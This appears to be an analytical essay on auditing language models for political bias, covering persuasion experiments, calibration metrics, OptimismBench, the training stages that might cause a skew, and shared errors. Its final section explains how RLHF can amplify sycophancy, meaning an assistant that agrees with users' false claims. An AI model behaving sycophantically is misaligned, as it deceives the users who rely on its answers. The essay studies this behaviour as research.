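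Another referee raised the same difficulty, asking whether the claim that Trump managed the COVID-19 response well is a checkable fact or a subjective argument. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, David Rand replied for the team that factual claims underpin the statements about character, and that these were inaccurate or "at least could be interpreted as such". That concession matters because the estimated US gap in the first message was wider in conversations about character (about 38 points) than in those about policy (about 31). After the first referee asked for a clearer distinction between planned and exploratory work, the team also labelled its accuracy analyses "post hoc", meaning that it had not registered them in advance.

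The team checked a related model, Perplexity's Sonar Pro, against three professional fact-checkers on 207 online articles that a Facebook algorithm had flagged. The model's ratings correlated at 0.79 with the fact-checkers' average, while the fact-checkers' ratings correlated at 0.62 with each other. Averaging removes some of the noise in individual ratings, so a fairer comparison with the 0.62 is the model's typical correlation with a single fact-checker, 0.69. On the 114 articles where the fact-checkers agreed, the model had a 97% chance of rating a true article above one that was not true. On the other 93, the chance was 79%.

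This is good evidence that the model can recognise false news articles, but weaker evidence about campaign arguments, which contain more opinion. The validation would also need separate results for left-favouring and right-favouring material.

The team also checked for political bias more directly, by showing 80 of the US statements, with the checker's evaluations, to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans. Average agreement with the evaluations was 4.37 on a six-point scale, and the least popular evaluation scored 3.63, just above the midpoint. Lin and colleagues conclude that bias in the checker can't explain the gap. The result does make a gross and obvious bias unlikely, but their conclusion is too strong, because people who have just read a confident explanation may go along with it. A better test would have asked them to score the statements before seeing the checker's verdict.

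### Four explanations for the gap

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Text on the right contains more falsehoods | Most models show a gap, on issues as well as candidates, and it narrows when they use more reliable sources |
| The checker is harsher on the right | The gap shrinks with a different checker and is widest where statements are hardest to verify |
| Models know the right's best arguments less well | The gap closes when a model receives accurate material written by that side's own experts |
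| Some candidates are harder to defend accurately | The gap changes with the candidate, even within one party |

Rand favours the first explanation. In 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections*, he argues that if the internet contains many more inaccurate claims from the right, models trained on it will pick up the same imbalance. The article adds that right-leaning politicians and members of the public tend to share more inaccurate information online than their counterparts on the left. The similar results from 12 other models fit this account, since those models were trained on much of the same text. But the same Perplexity checker scored all of them, so a skewed checker would explain the agreement equally well.

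The evidence that the checker is biased is mixed. Telling the Canadian chatbots to avoid facts left less to verify, but the gap between the sides grew from about 2 points to 7, as it would if the checker penalised one side's opinions. In Poland, the same instruction made no clear difference. If the checker were hostile to the right in general, that hostility would also have to be strong in the US and almost absent in Canada. A checker that relied on news coverage critical of Trump in particular would fit the pattern better.

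Vargiu and Nai suggest that persuasion by AI can exploit "imbalances in what the models 'know'". A model that has learned fewer sound arguments for one side will have to use weak ones sooner. A 2025 study in *Science* by Hackenburg and colleagues supports part of this account. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on both studies, reports that AI fact-checkers examined more than 460,000 claims and judged 15% to 40% of them likely misinformation, depending on the model. The models that gave the most information were the most persuasive but made the most errors. Rand, who worked on both studies, told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, that a chatbot that has to supply enough facts will "run out of good ones".

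Those error rates don't have a political direction, so they can't show that models run out of good facts sooner on the right. The US conversations provide some evidence against that idea. A chatbot that used its best facts first should have become less accurate over the conversation, but the pro-Trump chatbot's score rose by about 30 points between the first message and the fourth. The participants' replies may have steered it toward topics on which it was more accurate.

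The differences between countries suggest that the gap depends on the candidates. Rand told Scientific American that the pro-Trump model in particular made far more inaccurate claims than the others. A model advocating for a candidate who has often made false statements will score badly if it repeats them or praises the candidate's honesty. A left-leaning candidate with a similar record should cause the same problem. This explanation accounts for the large US gap, the much smaller ones elsewhere and the absence of a gap on psychedelics. But the experiments also differed in their models and instructions, and legalising psychedelics isn't a typical left-right issue.

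Causes specific to Trump therefore seem the most likely reason for most of the US gap, whether in his record, the text about him or how the checker treats him. The smaller gaps in Canada and Poland could come from any of the four sources. Having the chatbots argue for several Republicans and several Democrats, with checkers that use different sources, would separate these explanations much better than adding more models.

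### Changing the sources a chatbot can use

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) comes closer to testing the effect of sources. Its two fact-checking chatbots used the same model, GPT 5.1, but one could search only left-leaning outlets, such as The Guardian and Mother Jones, and the other only right-leaning ones, such as Fox News and Breitbart. Both had to cite an established fact-checking source where possible. In two experiments with 705 participants in total, the chatbots judged headlines from a set of 132, half of them true and half favourable to each party.

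| Chatbot | True headlines labelled correctly | False headlines labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 88–91% | 90–91% |
| Right-leaning | 80–86% | 85–91% |

Accuracy depended partly on which outlets each chatbot could search. The chatbots used the same underlying model, so its general ability can't explain the difference in their accuracy. But the instructions also told each chatbot to adopt a left-leaning or right-leaning outlook, and either the outlook or the sources could have lowered accuracy. A chatbot could also answer "unverifiable", which doesn't count as correct, so it may have missed some true headlines because its permitted outlets hadn't covered the story.

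The difference is also small. A gap of 6 percentage points on 66 true headlines is about four headlines. The thousands of conversations provide little more evidence than checking each headline once would, because the chatbots' verdicts on the same headline rarely changed.

These accuracy rates don't show which party the mistakes helped. But a separate group of Americans rated how good each headline would be for each party for the study, and an evaluator could use those ratings to determine which party each error helped.

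### Must an honest and harmless model lean left?

The AI ethics researcher Thilo Hagendorff takes the objection further in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025), arguing that successful training should produce a left lean. "Aligned" here means trained to follow a set of intended principles. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Developers try to make models helpful, honest and harmless.
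2. Honesty requires respect for empirical truth, which conflicts with right-wing positions more often than with left-wing ones.
3. Harmlessness requires avoiding harm and treating people fairly and inclusively, which fits left-wing principles better than right-wing ones.
4. A model that is honest and harmless must therefore lean left.
5. Researchers who treat this lean as a problem are in effect arguing against alignment.

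The first premise describes common practice, but the rest of the argument leaves out helpfulness. A model that helps only one side with its speeches is less helpful to everyone else. Hagendorff could reasonably reply that helpfulness should give way when a request involves falsehood or harm, but an accurate speech in favour of lower taxes involves neither.

Whether the second premise is true depends on which facts are in question. It may seem obvious for climate science, but the left has its own falsehoods, such as the exaggerated figures for child hunger in the Just Facts quiz. A defender can answer that a few examples don't refute a claim about averages, and can cite evidence that people on the right share more inaccurate information. But false posts by a party's supporters don't make its values or policies false. The balance of falsehoods can also change between countries and decades,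 so the premise can support a conclusion about what tends to be true, but not about what must be true.

Critics of the third premise can point out that conservatives also want to prevent harm. Someone who considers abortion the killing of a child, or who thinks lenient sentencing exposes people to crime, is appealing to harm as much as any progressive. A defender could reply that developers' rules in practice concentrate on harms such as demeaning minorities, and that right-wing positions break those rules more often. That may well explain why current models lean left, but the lean would then result from how companies have defined harm, and they could define it differently.

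The word "must" in the fourth step is hard to reconcile with how much models differ. In The Washington Post's test, most of GPT-5.5's answers took only the left's side, while nearly all of Gemini's presented both sides. Hagendorff could count Gemini's argument for conquering territory as a failure of harmlessness, but balanced answers on taxes would be harder to count that way.

The fifth step also treats a slant in opinion as a skew in errors. Honesty may lead a model to agree with the left more often, but each false statement it makes still falls short of the accuracy that honesty aims for. Measuring which side those statements favor therefore helps developers who want truthful models.

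Hagendorff's side has a better reply, based on acceptance thresholds. Suppose 60% of right-favouring claims and 40% of left-favouring claims are false, and a model separates true from false equally well on both sides, with a d′ of 1.8. To make as few errors as possible, it should have a higher threshold for accepting right-favouring claims, because they are false more often. The best thresholds are c = ln(1.5)/1.8 = 0.23 for right-favouring claims and −0.23 for left-favouring ones. With 1,000 claims from each side, the errors are as follows.

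| Thresholds | Errors favouring the left | Errors favouring the right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for both sides | 147 | 221 | 368 |
| Set to minimise errors | 200 | 156 | 356 |

A model trained only for accuracy could therefore make errors that favour the left, even though more false claims circulate on the right. This is unfair, because the model rejects some right-favouring claims that it would accept on the same evidence if they favoured the left. In this example, the double standard prevents only 12 errors in 2,000 judgements. On a test with equal numbers of true and false claims from each side, the same model's errors would favour the left by about two to one.

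## Calibration by topic and by direction

Directional bias can appear in the probabilities a model assigns to its claims as well as in its errors. Suppose the evidence that unemployment fell under a left-wing governor is as strong as the evidence that it fell under a right-wing one, but a model gives the first claim a probability of 85% and the second 60%. It would answer "yes" in both cases, so counting right and wrong answers would not reveal the difference.

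### Calibration and its usual score

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, drops the signs, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

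| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 25 | 50% | +10 points |
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | +10 points |

Here the ECE is ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10 points, and the model is overconfident throughout. If 35 of the less confident answers had been right instead of 25, the gap in that row would be −10 and the ECE would still be 10 points, but the model's average confidence and accuracy would both be 75%.

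For this reason Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, report both ECE and overconfidence, which they define as average confidence minus accuracy. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. The models' confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, but nearly all were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

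In one test, the models guessed the age at which a person would die and stated how likely the guess was to fall within a given number of years of the actual age. For a margin of one year, they averaged 34.2% confidence when the true probability, taken from life tables, was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, they averaged 80.5% when the true probability was 92.0%. Michael and colleagues explain this as regression toward the mean, since confidence is a noisy signal that changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. A model may therefore be overconfident on one political topic and underconfident on another only because the first is harder.

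### Opposite errors that cancel

Pooling topics can hide miscalibration completely. Suppose a model states 80% confidence in 100 answers about the economy and gets 70 right, then states 80% confidence in 100 answers about crime and gets 90 right. It is overconfident by 10 points on the economy and underconfident by 10 on crime. But all 200 answers fall into the same confidence bin, and 160 of them, or 80%, are right, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. The errors cancel because ECE averages the answers in each bin before taking the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy.

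*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is too sure of its academic citations and not sure enough of the capitals of US states. Such a model could still look perfectly calibrated on average.

Checking calibration separately for each topic may not be enough to reveal a bias. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, predicted how likely the answers of a small model, Qwen3-8B, were to be correct, and adjusted the predictions to be calibrated on each topic. For computer security answers with a predicted probability of 70–80%, the average prediction was 76.1% and the accuracy was 74.7%. But when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only 50.0% were correct, compared with 90.6% of the rest, even though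 the average prediction was about 76% for both groups. A political lean could go undetected in the same way within a topic that looks well calibrated.

### The signed gap on each side

The signed calibration gap is the average stated probability minus the actual frequency. To look for a political lean, an evaluator asks the model how likely each claim is to be true, then calculates the gap separately for claims whose truth would favour the left and claims whose truth would favour the right. The model's confidence in its own answer can't replace this probability, because a confident rejection of a left-favouring claim favours the right.

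Suppose that half of the claims in every group are true. Three invented models show how the gaps can differ:

| Model | Economy, left-favouring | Economy, right-favouring | Crime, left-favouring | Crime, right-favouring | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally overconfident about every claim | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Poorly calibrated on crime | 0 | 0 | +20 | +20 | +10 |
| Shifted toward the left | +10 | −10 | +10 | −10 | 0 |

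The average of the left-favouring and right-favouring gaps measures how much a model overstates claims in general, and half the difference between them measures how far it leans to one side. Only the last model leans, by 10 points, even though its overall gap is zero.

The left-favouring and right-favouring claims should have about the same share of true claims. Suppose 70% of the left-favouring claims are true but only 30% of the right-favouring ones. A model whose probabilities are too extreme on every subject might give the left-favouring claims an average probability of 80% and the right-favouring ones 20%. Those averages would be 10 points too high and 10 points too low, the same pattern as in a model that leans left.

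When the share of true claims differs between sides, a model that treats both sides equally can also be miscalibrated on each. In the earlier example, 60% of right-favouring claims and 40% of left-favouring ones were false. A model whose ratings did not depend on which side a claim favoured would assign a 50% probability of being true whenever the evidence was evenly balanced. Of the claims with this rating, 60% of the left-favouring ones and 40% of the right-favouring ones would be true. The gaps of −10 points on the left and +10 on the right would suggest a lean to the right, even though the model treated the same evidence alike on both sides. Using equal shares of true claims on each side avoids both problems.

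A model's confidence in a claim also depends on who appears to have made it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*) found that six open-weight models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. An evaluator should therefore attribute all claims to the user or all of them to the model.

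*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) comes close to measuring signed gaps on a political axis. During the 2024 US election campaign, models predicted daily what percentage of voters would view each candidate favourably. All nine model configurations in the comparison overstated Kamala Harris's favourability relative to five polls. The median prediction was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polls' average. The errors for Donald Trump were smaller, and their direction depended on the poll.

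The models had to divide 100% between "favorable", "unfavorable" and "omit", so a tendency to overstate every percentage can't explain the result. But the study included only one favourability question about each candidate. Repeating it daily shows that the error about Harris was stable, but doesn't show that the models would overstate the popularity of other Democrats.

### Calibration regression

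A regression can separate extreme probabilities, difficult topics and a lean. The evaluator models the log-odds that a claim is true as

log-odds(true) = α_topic + β × log-odds(stated probability) + γ × side,

where side is +½ for a left-favouring claim and −½ for a right-favouring one. For a perfectly calibrated model, every α is 0, β is 1 and γ is 0.

- A β below 1 means that the model's probabilities are too extreme.
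- A negative α for a topic means that claims on it are true less often than the model's probabilities imply.
- A negative γ means that left-favouring claims are true less often than right-favouring claims with the same stated probability, so the model leans left.

For example, with γ = −0.8, β = 1 and α = 0, claims that a model rates at 70% would be true 61% of the time if they favour the left and 78% of the time if they favour the right. The model whose probabilities are too extreme, with averages of 80% and 20%, would get a β below 1 and a γ close to zero, as long as its probabilities vary among the claims favouring each side. If it gave every left-favouring claim 80% and every right-favouring one 20%, the regression could not separate the effect of extreme probabilities from that of a political lean.

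With a single γ, the regression assumes the same lean on every topic. An evaluator who suspects a left lean on the economy and a right lean on crime needs a separate γ for each topic, and many more claims to estimate them.

### Multicalibration

Detommaso and colleagues use a related regression to correct a model's confidence. It adds an adjustment for each group of answers, and the groups may overlap. This brings the average error in every group to zero, but within a group, overconfident answers at 90% confidence could still cancel out underconfident ones at 60%.

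Multicalibration is a stricter standard. It requires stated probabilities to match actual frequencies at every level of confidence within every group on a list. One claim might belong to the groups "left-favouring", "crime", "left-favouring claims about crime" and "questions in Hindi". The standard procedure for achieving this works as follows:

1. Compare stated probability with actual frequency for every combination of group and confidence level.
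2. Find the combination that contributes most to the error, taking its size into account.
3. Move the probabilities in that combination to the actual frequency.
4. Repeat until no group has an error above a chosen limit.

The repetition is necessary because the groups overlap, so correcting the claims about crime may worsen the calibration of left-favouring claims. The usual error measure squares each gap, which removes its sign, so an evaluator interested in direction must also keep the signed gaps from step 1.

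### Sample sizes and the search for a gap

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the left-favouring and right-favouring gaps, an evaluator needs up to about 390 independent claims on each side. If the model usually states probabilities near 90% and is roughly calibrated, about 140 per side are enough, because the outcomes vary less around its predictions. Testing ten topics separately could take 7,800 claims in total, and testing five confidence levels within each topic could take 39,000.

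*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) derives how the data needed to build multicalibrated predictions grows as the permitted error shrinks. With a fixed list of groups, halving the error takes about four times as much data, as it does for ordinary calibration. If the list can grow as the permitted error shrinks, halving the error can take about eight times as much. An auditor therefore has good reason to choose a short list of topics and keep to it.

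Small groups also make corrections unreliable. Detommaso and colleagues reduce this problem by grouping all answers at or below a confidence level, instead of only those at that level, so each correction uses more data.

If checking every answer is too expensive, a model's confidence can help people choose which ones to check, even when it is badly calibrated. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) simulated audits of GPT-5.5's accuracy in which people checked only 200 answers. When they checked the same number from each confidence level, the accuracy estimate was typically off by 4.6 points. When they checked more answers from the levels that contained more answers, the error fell to 2.5 points.

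Searching many topics for a gap risks false alarms, just as testing many chatbots does. With 20 independent topics, a perfectly calibrated model has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% level. If each topic has 50 claims and the model's probabilities are near 50%, the largest of the 20 gaps will be at least 15 points about half the time. An evaluator could easily publish that chance gap as a finding about a topic such as immigration.

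The remedies are to name the topics beforehand, correct for the number of tests with Holm's method, or search for gaps in half of the claims and test any that appear on the other half. The regression can also treat the topic intercepts as random effects, which pulls estimates for topics with few claims toward the average.

### Measurements by subject and language

Recent studies find miscalibration in most of the settings they test, but they seldom separate claims by political side. Choi and colleagues tested eight models on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with images, and found all of them overconfident on average, by up to 59.6 points. Claude Sonnet 5's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10.1 points, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 10.8 points. ECE is always at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Because the two figures are so close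 here, nearly all of the model's miscalibration is overconfidence.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that weaker models were also overconfident, without exception, on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult ten-option questions. The models got only 16% to 29% right. The study recommends reporting signed gaps alongside ECE. Overconfidence tends to rise with difficulty, so these results don't show that the models would be equally overconfident about easy political facts.

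The language of a test can change the size and direction of a model's calibration error. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested eight families of fairly small models in more than 100 languages. On a general knowledge test in 15 of them, Llama 3 had an ECE of 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in the others, where the team describes it as underconfident. Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in English and the other languages.

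That description of Llama 3 can't hold for every language. In Chinese, its published accuracy is 23.1% and its ECE is 41.9%. Confidence can't fall below zero, so underconfidence can contribute at most 23.1 points to the ECE. Unless one of these figures is wrong, the model was also substantially overconfident in Chinese. Averaging over languages, like averaging over topics, can hide errors of opposite sign.

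*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) examines confident wording rather than numerical confidence. GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. These error rates matter because readers see wording more often than probabilities. However, they don't give a calibration gap, since a phrase such as "I'm certain" has no exact percentage to compare with the error rate.

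*Polistemics* (2026) scores answers about German parties with a rubric that includes how well each answer conveys uncertainty. When models had complete information, their answers scored between 94% and 99% for each party. With imperfect information, the gap between the best-scoring and worst-scoring parties averaged 4.7 points for a GPT model, 8.3 for Claude and 11.9 for Qwen. Differences in conveying uncertainty and in faithfulness to sources caused most of these gaps. But a low score for conveying uncertainty does not show whether the answer made the party look better or worse.

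### Accuracy by region in the Stanford news audit

Chatbots can differ in accuracy between regions without differing in calibration. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the audit that Stanford HAI summarised. On each of 14 days in February 2026, the team wrote 25 multiple-choice questions for each of six regional BBC services, based on that day's reporting. The six chatbots, all with web search, gave 12,600 answers in total.

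| BBC service | Accuracy, average of six chatbots |
|---|---|
| Hindi | 79.3% |
| US and Canada, French for Africa, Arabic, Russian, Turkish | 88.9–91.3% |

All six chatbots did worst in Hindi. Part of the difference came from the choice of stories, because BBC Hindi carried more local, transport and education news, topics on which the chatbots did poorly everywhere. The gap was smaller among questions on the same topic, but it remained.

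Most errors came from search. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot failed to find relevant material, and in 32.7% it found a related source with different details. For example, BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners, but a chatbot answered 10% after finding an English-language site that gave 10–12%.

The audit measured accuracy and citations, but not stated confidence. A chatbot with 79% confidence in Hindi and 90% elsewhere would be well calibrated in every region, even though Hindi speakers got about twice as many wrong answers. A chatbot with 90% confidence everywhere would be overconfident by about 11 points in Hindi. One with 79% confidence everywhere would be calibrated only in Hindi, where it was least accurate.

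Adding a confidence question to the audit would provide the missing data. The 350 questions per region are enough to measure one chatbot's signed gap in Hindi to within about 4 points. Finding a political lean would also require a probability for each claim and a label for the side it favours.

Calibration also depends on the form of the question. On 850 matched answers, the chatbots were right 86.9% of the time when given multiple-choice options and 70% to 71% of the time without them. A chatbot that learned from the multiple-choice version to state 87% confidence would be overconfident by about 16 points when people asked the same questions without options.

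### OptimismBench

Cho and Koshiyama published OptimismBench in July 2026 as an attempt to detect directional bias without knowing the truth. It has 60 scenarios, ten each about everyday life, study, work projects, business, public policy and health habits. In one, a clothing store is deciding whether to sell online. The model estimates the probability that the online channel will become profitable and, in a separate request, the probability that it will not. The benchmark's score, Skew, is the amount by which the sum of the two probabilities exceeds 100%.

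The study tested 16 models from eight developers, asking each question five or ten times. The 14 models it classes as optimistic scored from +4.2 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to +16.6 (GLM-4.7-flash). The two it classes as pessimistic, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored −5.1 and −7.7. All of these scores are unlikely to be due to chance. In a comparison of 17 models in six languages, scores typically varied by 7.2 points between models but by only 1.5 points between languages for the same model.

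The inconsistency is therefore real. But swapping success and failure leaves the score unchanged, and a little algebra shows what it measures instead of optimism. Let p be the true probability of success as a percentage, a the amount by which a model overstates any outcome it is asked about, and b its lean toward success. Then

P(success) = p + a + b

P(failure) = (100 − p) + a − b

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100 = 2a.

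A consistent lean toward optimism or pessimism cancels out in the score. If success and failure are equally likely, a consistently optimistic model that assigns 70% to success and 30% to failure scores 0. A model with no lean that overstates both probabilities by 5 points scores +10, the same as GPT-5.4. Optimism raises the score if it affects only the answer about success, but so does pessimism if it affects only the answer about failure.

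The study's own breakdown for six models, from a smaller pilot, shows how much this matters.

| Model | Average P(success) | Average P(failure) | Skew | P(success) − P(failure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | −7.5 |
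| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −5.5 |

Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro are classified as optimistic and Sonnet as pessimistic, even though Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated failure as more likely than success by a wider margin than Sonnet did. Cho and Koshiyama recognise part of the problem when they describe GPT-5.4-mini's result as inflation of both probabilities rather than directional optimism. The same objection applies to the whole classification.

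The last column does change with a model's lean, but it also depends on how likely success really was. All the models judged the same scenarios, so the column can still be used to compare them. Gemini 3 Flash leaned about 5 points further toward success than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is half the difference between their values of +2.6 and −7.5. This doesn't show which of the two was closer to the truth.

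A single inconsistent pair is also not enough to tell which answer is wrong. GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and a 20% chance of failing. Either estimate may have been too low, or both may have been wrong.

The benchmark includes a control of 15 questions with stated or easily calculated probabilities, such as the chance of admission to a graduate programme that accepts 25% of applicants. All the models gave the correct figures, so the control score was 0.00. This shows that they could use the scale and handle the reversed question. It doesn't rule out a general tendency to overstate probabilities, because the models had nothing to estimate. A better control would use uncertain outcomes that are neither good nor bad, such as which of two similar rooms a committee will choose. If the models' probabilities for these outcomes also added up to 110%, optimism could not be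 the reason.

A pilot with ten scenarios and seven models applied the same formula to recommendations. Six models had negative scores, which the study interprets as caution about acting. Llama 3.3 70B scored −69.6, meaning its ratings for acting and for not acting added up to only about 30. A cautious model would rate acting low and not acting high, for a total of about 100. Llama seems to have tended to recommend neither.

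The paired questions are much more useful when the truth is known. If an evaluator asks for the probability of a political claim and, separately, of its negation, the model's general overstatement, a, is half the amount by which the two answers add up to more than 100%. Subtracting a from the probability of the claim corrects for this overstatement. For example, if a model gives a left-favouring claim 70% and its negation 50%, a is 10 points and the corrected estimate is 60%. If only half of the left-favouring claims it rates this way are true, the model leans left on them by 10 points.

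## What a skew reveals about training

Suppose an audit shows that 70% of a chatbot's political errors favour the left, on questions where an unbiased model's errors would divide evenly. Many people would conclude that the company's post-training gave the model its lean. That conclusion rests on three premises:

1. The skew is real, and does not come from the questions, the labels or chance.
2. The skew appears, or changes, at a particular stage of training.
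3. Nothing else that differed between the measurements produced the change. The main suspects are search results, cues about the user, and the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places before every conversation.

If all three are true, something in that stage caused the skew. They don't identify what it was, or show that anyone intended it.

### Testing the premises

A skew may come from the audit rather than the model. Asking the same questions before and after a training stage doesn't fully rule this out. If the questions that tempt a model into right-leaning falsehoods are easier, a model that improves mainly on easy questions will show a growing skew to the left even if its politics haven't changed. A better check is to use mirrored pairs of questions written by people with different political views, and raters who don't know which version of the model wrote each answer.

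Showing when a skew appeared is also hard, because base models often ignore instructions or write incoherent text. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) points out that this noise could hide an existing lean. Suppose the underlying split is 70:30 both before and after post-training, but half of the base model's errors are random answers that divide evenly. Its errors will split 60:40, and post-training will seem to have raised the larger share by ten percentage points. An evaluator can reduce this problem by comparing the probabilities each version assigns to the possible answers, which doesn't require the base model to write a usable reply.

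Testing every checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, narrows the search further. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) did this for a bias toward harmless options in the OLMo 3 and 3.1 models, whose developers publish their checkpoints. In the Instruct version, an ordinary assistant, the bias stayed flat while the model learned to imitate example answers, then jumped at preference optimisation, when the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The Think version, built for reasoning, went through the same stages without a jump.

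The likely reason is that the two versions learned from different pairs. The Instruct pairs ranked chat replies, while the Think pairs contrasted a strong model's reasoning with a weak one's. The content of the pairs seems to matter more than preference optimisation in general, though someone who saw only the Instruct results might have blamed the method. The study didn't measure false statements, but an evaluator could track signed errors across checkpoints in the same way.

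Other causes are easier to exclude. An evaluator can turn off web search or give every version the same documents, and can use a developer interface that adds no company instructions. If the skew disappears without search, training alone can't explain it. For user cues, a suitable design is the one in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), which independently varies whether a prompt includes the user's political identity and whether it includes the user's opinion. This separates agreement with what users say from guesses about what users of a certain kind want to hear.

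### Fame and political content in training text

Training text can skew a model's errors even if every sentence in it is true. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten open-weight models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for each river's length. The models often chose the wrong river even when the lengths they gave were in the right order. Their choices depended partly on which name came first, which was more popular, and which was more closely associated with words like "longest".

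Such cues often agree with the truth. Mount Everest, for example, is famous because it is so tall. The team therefore built a balanced set of questions in which each cue pointed to the right answer half the time, independently of the others. They then divided the models' accuracy when a cue pointed to the right answer by their accuracy when it pointed to the wrong one. This risk ratio reached almost 2 for word order in the smallest Qwen model, and was about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity in models of all sizes. Reasoning before answering made the models rely more on their own figures.

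A model that tends to pick the more famous person could appear politically biased. Suppose an evaluator asks which of two governors saw more employment growth, and the left-wing governor is always the more famous. The model is right 72% of the time when the famous governor is the correct answer and 60% of the time otherwise, a risk ratio of 1.2. With 100 questions of each kind, it wrongly picks the left-wing governor 40 times and the right-wing one 28 times.

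If the evaluator instead asks under which governor crime rose more, the same model will wrongly name the left-wing governor 40 times and the right-wing one 28 times, so its errors now favour the right. A political lean would favour the same side on both subjects, so an audit should include both questions where the larger number looks good and questions where it looks bad.

The political content of the text may matter too. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* examined samples from the training data of three open models. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6 in the pretraining data, and by factors of 4.5 and 6.3 in two sets of post-training data for OLMo 3. On eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly with the models' own (0.88 on average). OLMo 3's base model already leaned in the same direction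 as its later versions.

That correlation is weaker evidence of a cause than it looks, because the pretraining datasets' stances correlate with each other at 0.96 on average. A model's stances would probably match a dataset it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own training data. Training the same model on different mixtures of text would be a better test. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found no significant correlation between an earlier OLMo model's leanings on Supreme Court cases and its post-training data, but at most 15 of the 32 cases had any relevant documents in that data. Both studies also concern opinions rather than false statements.

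### Wrong answers that models share

If similar training text causes a skew, different companies' models should share specific wrong answers as well as an overall lean. They do share many such answers. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had 13 models write multiple-choice questions about invented concepts, such as the "Peterson interaction" in physics, and answer each other's questions. In 54% of cases, the answering model picked the option marked as correct by the model that wrote the question, compared with 25% by chance. The figure rose to 86% when the model writing the question first wrote a paragraph about the concept, even though the answering model never saw that paragraph.

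Some of the answers could be guessed from the questions. After such a paragraph, the intended option was often the longest, and the researchers guessed correctly 55% of the time. The models still did much better. The base versions of some recent small models also scored well, so post-training isn't necessary for this kind of agreement.

Models share errors on real questions too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models are more likely to agree when they are wrong.

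Ten chatbots with the same skew provide much less evidence than ten independent results would. Their agreement makes it unlikely that one company's decision caused the skew, but it doesn't show that pretraining text did. Companies may also use similar post-training data, or the questions may contain an unusually tempting wrong option.

Comparing assistants built from the same base model could help separate these causes. If pretraining is responsible, two assistants with the same base model and different post-training should share more wrong answers than two with different base models and the same post-training. Each question needs at least three options, because with only two, assistants that both get it wrong must give the same answer.

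### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how human ratings can produce it. Raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the assistant is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters favour agreement, the reward model gives it higher scores, and training on those scores can make the assistant more sycophantic.

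Some invented numbers show how large the amplification can be. Suppose raters choose a false answer that agrees with the user over a true one that doesn't 55% of the time. A standard reward model will score the false answer higher by ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. In the usual formula, training then multiplies the odds of the false answer by

e^(0.20/β),

where a smaller β lets the model move further from its earlier behaviour. With β = 0.1, the odds rise about 7.4 times. A model that gave the false answer 20% of the time before would now give it 65% of the time.

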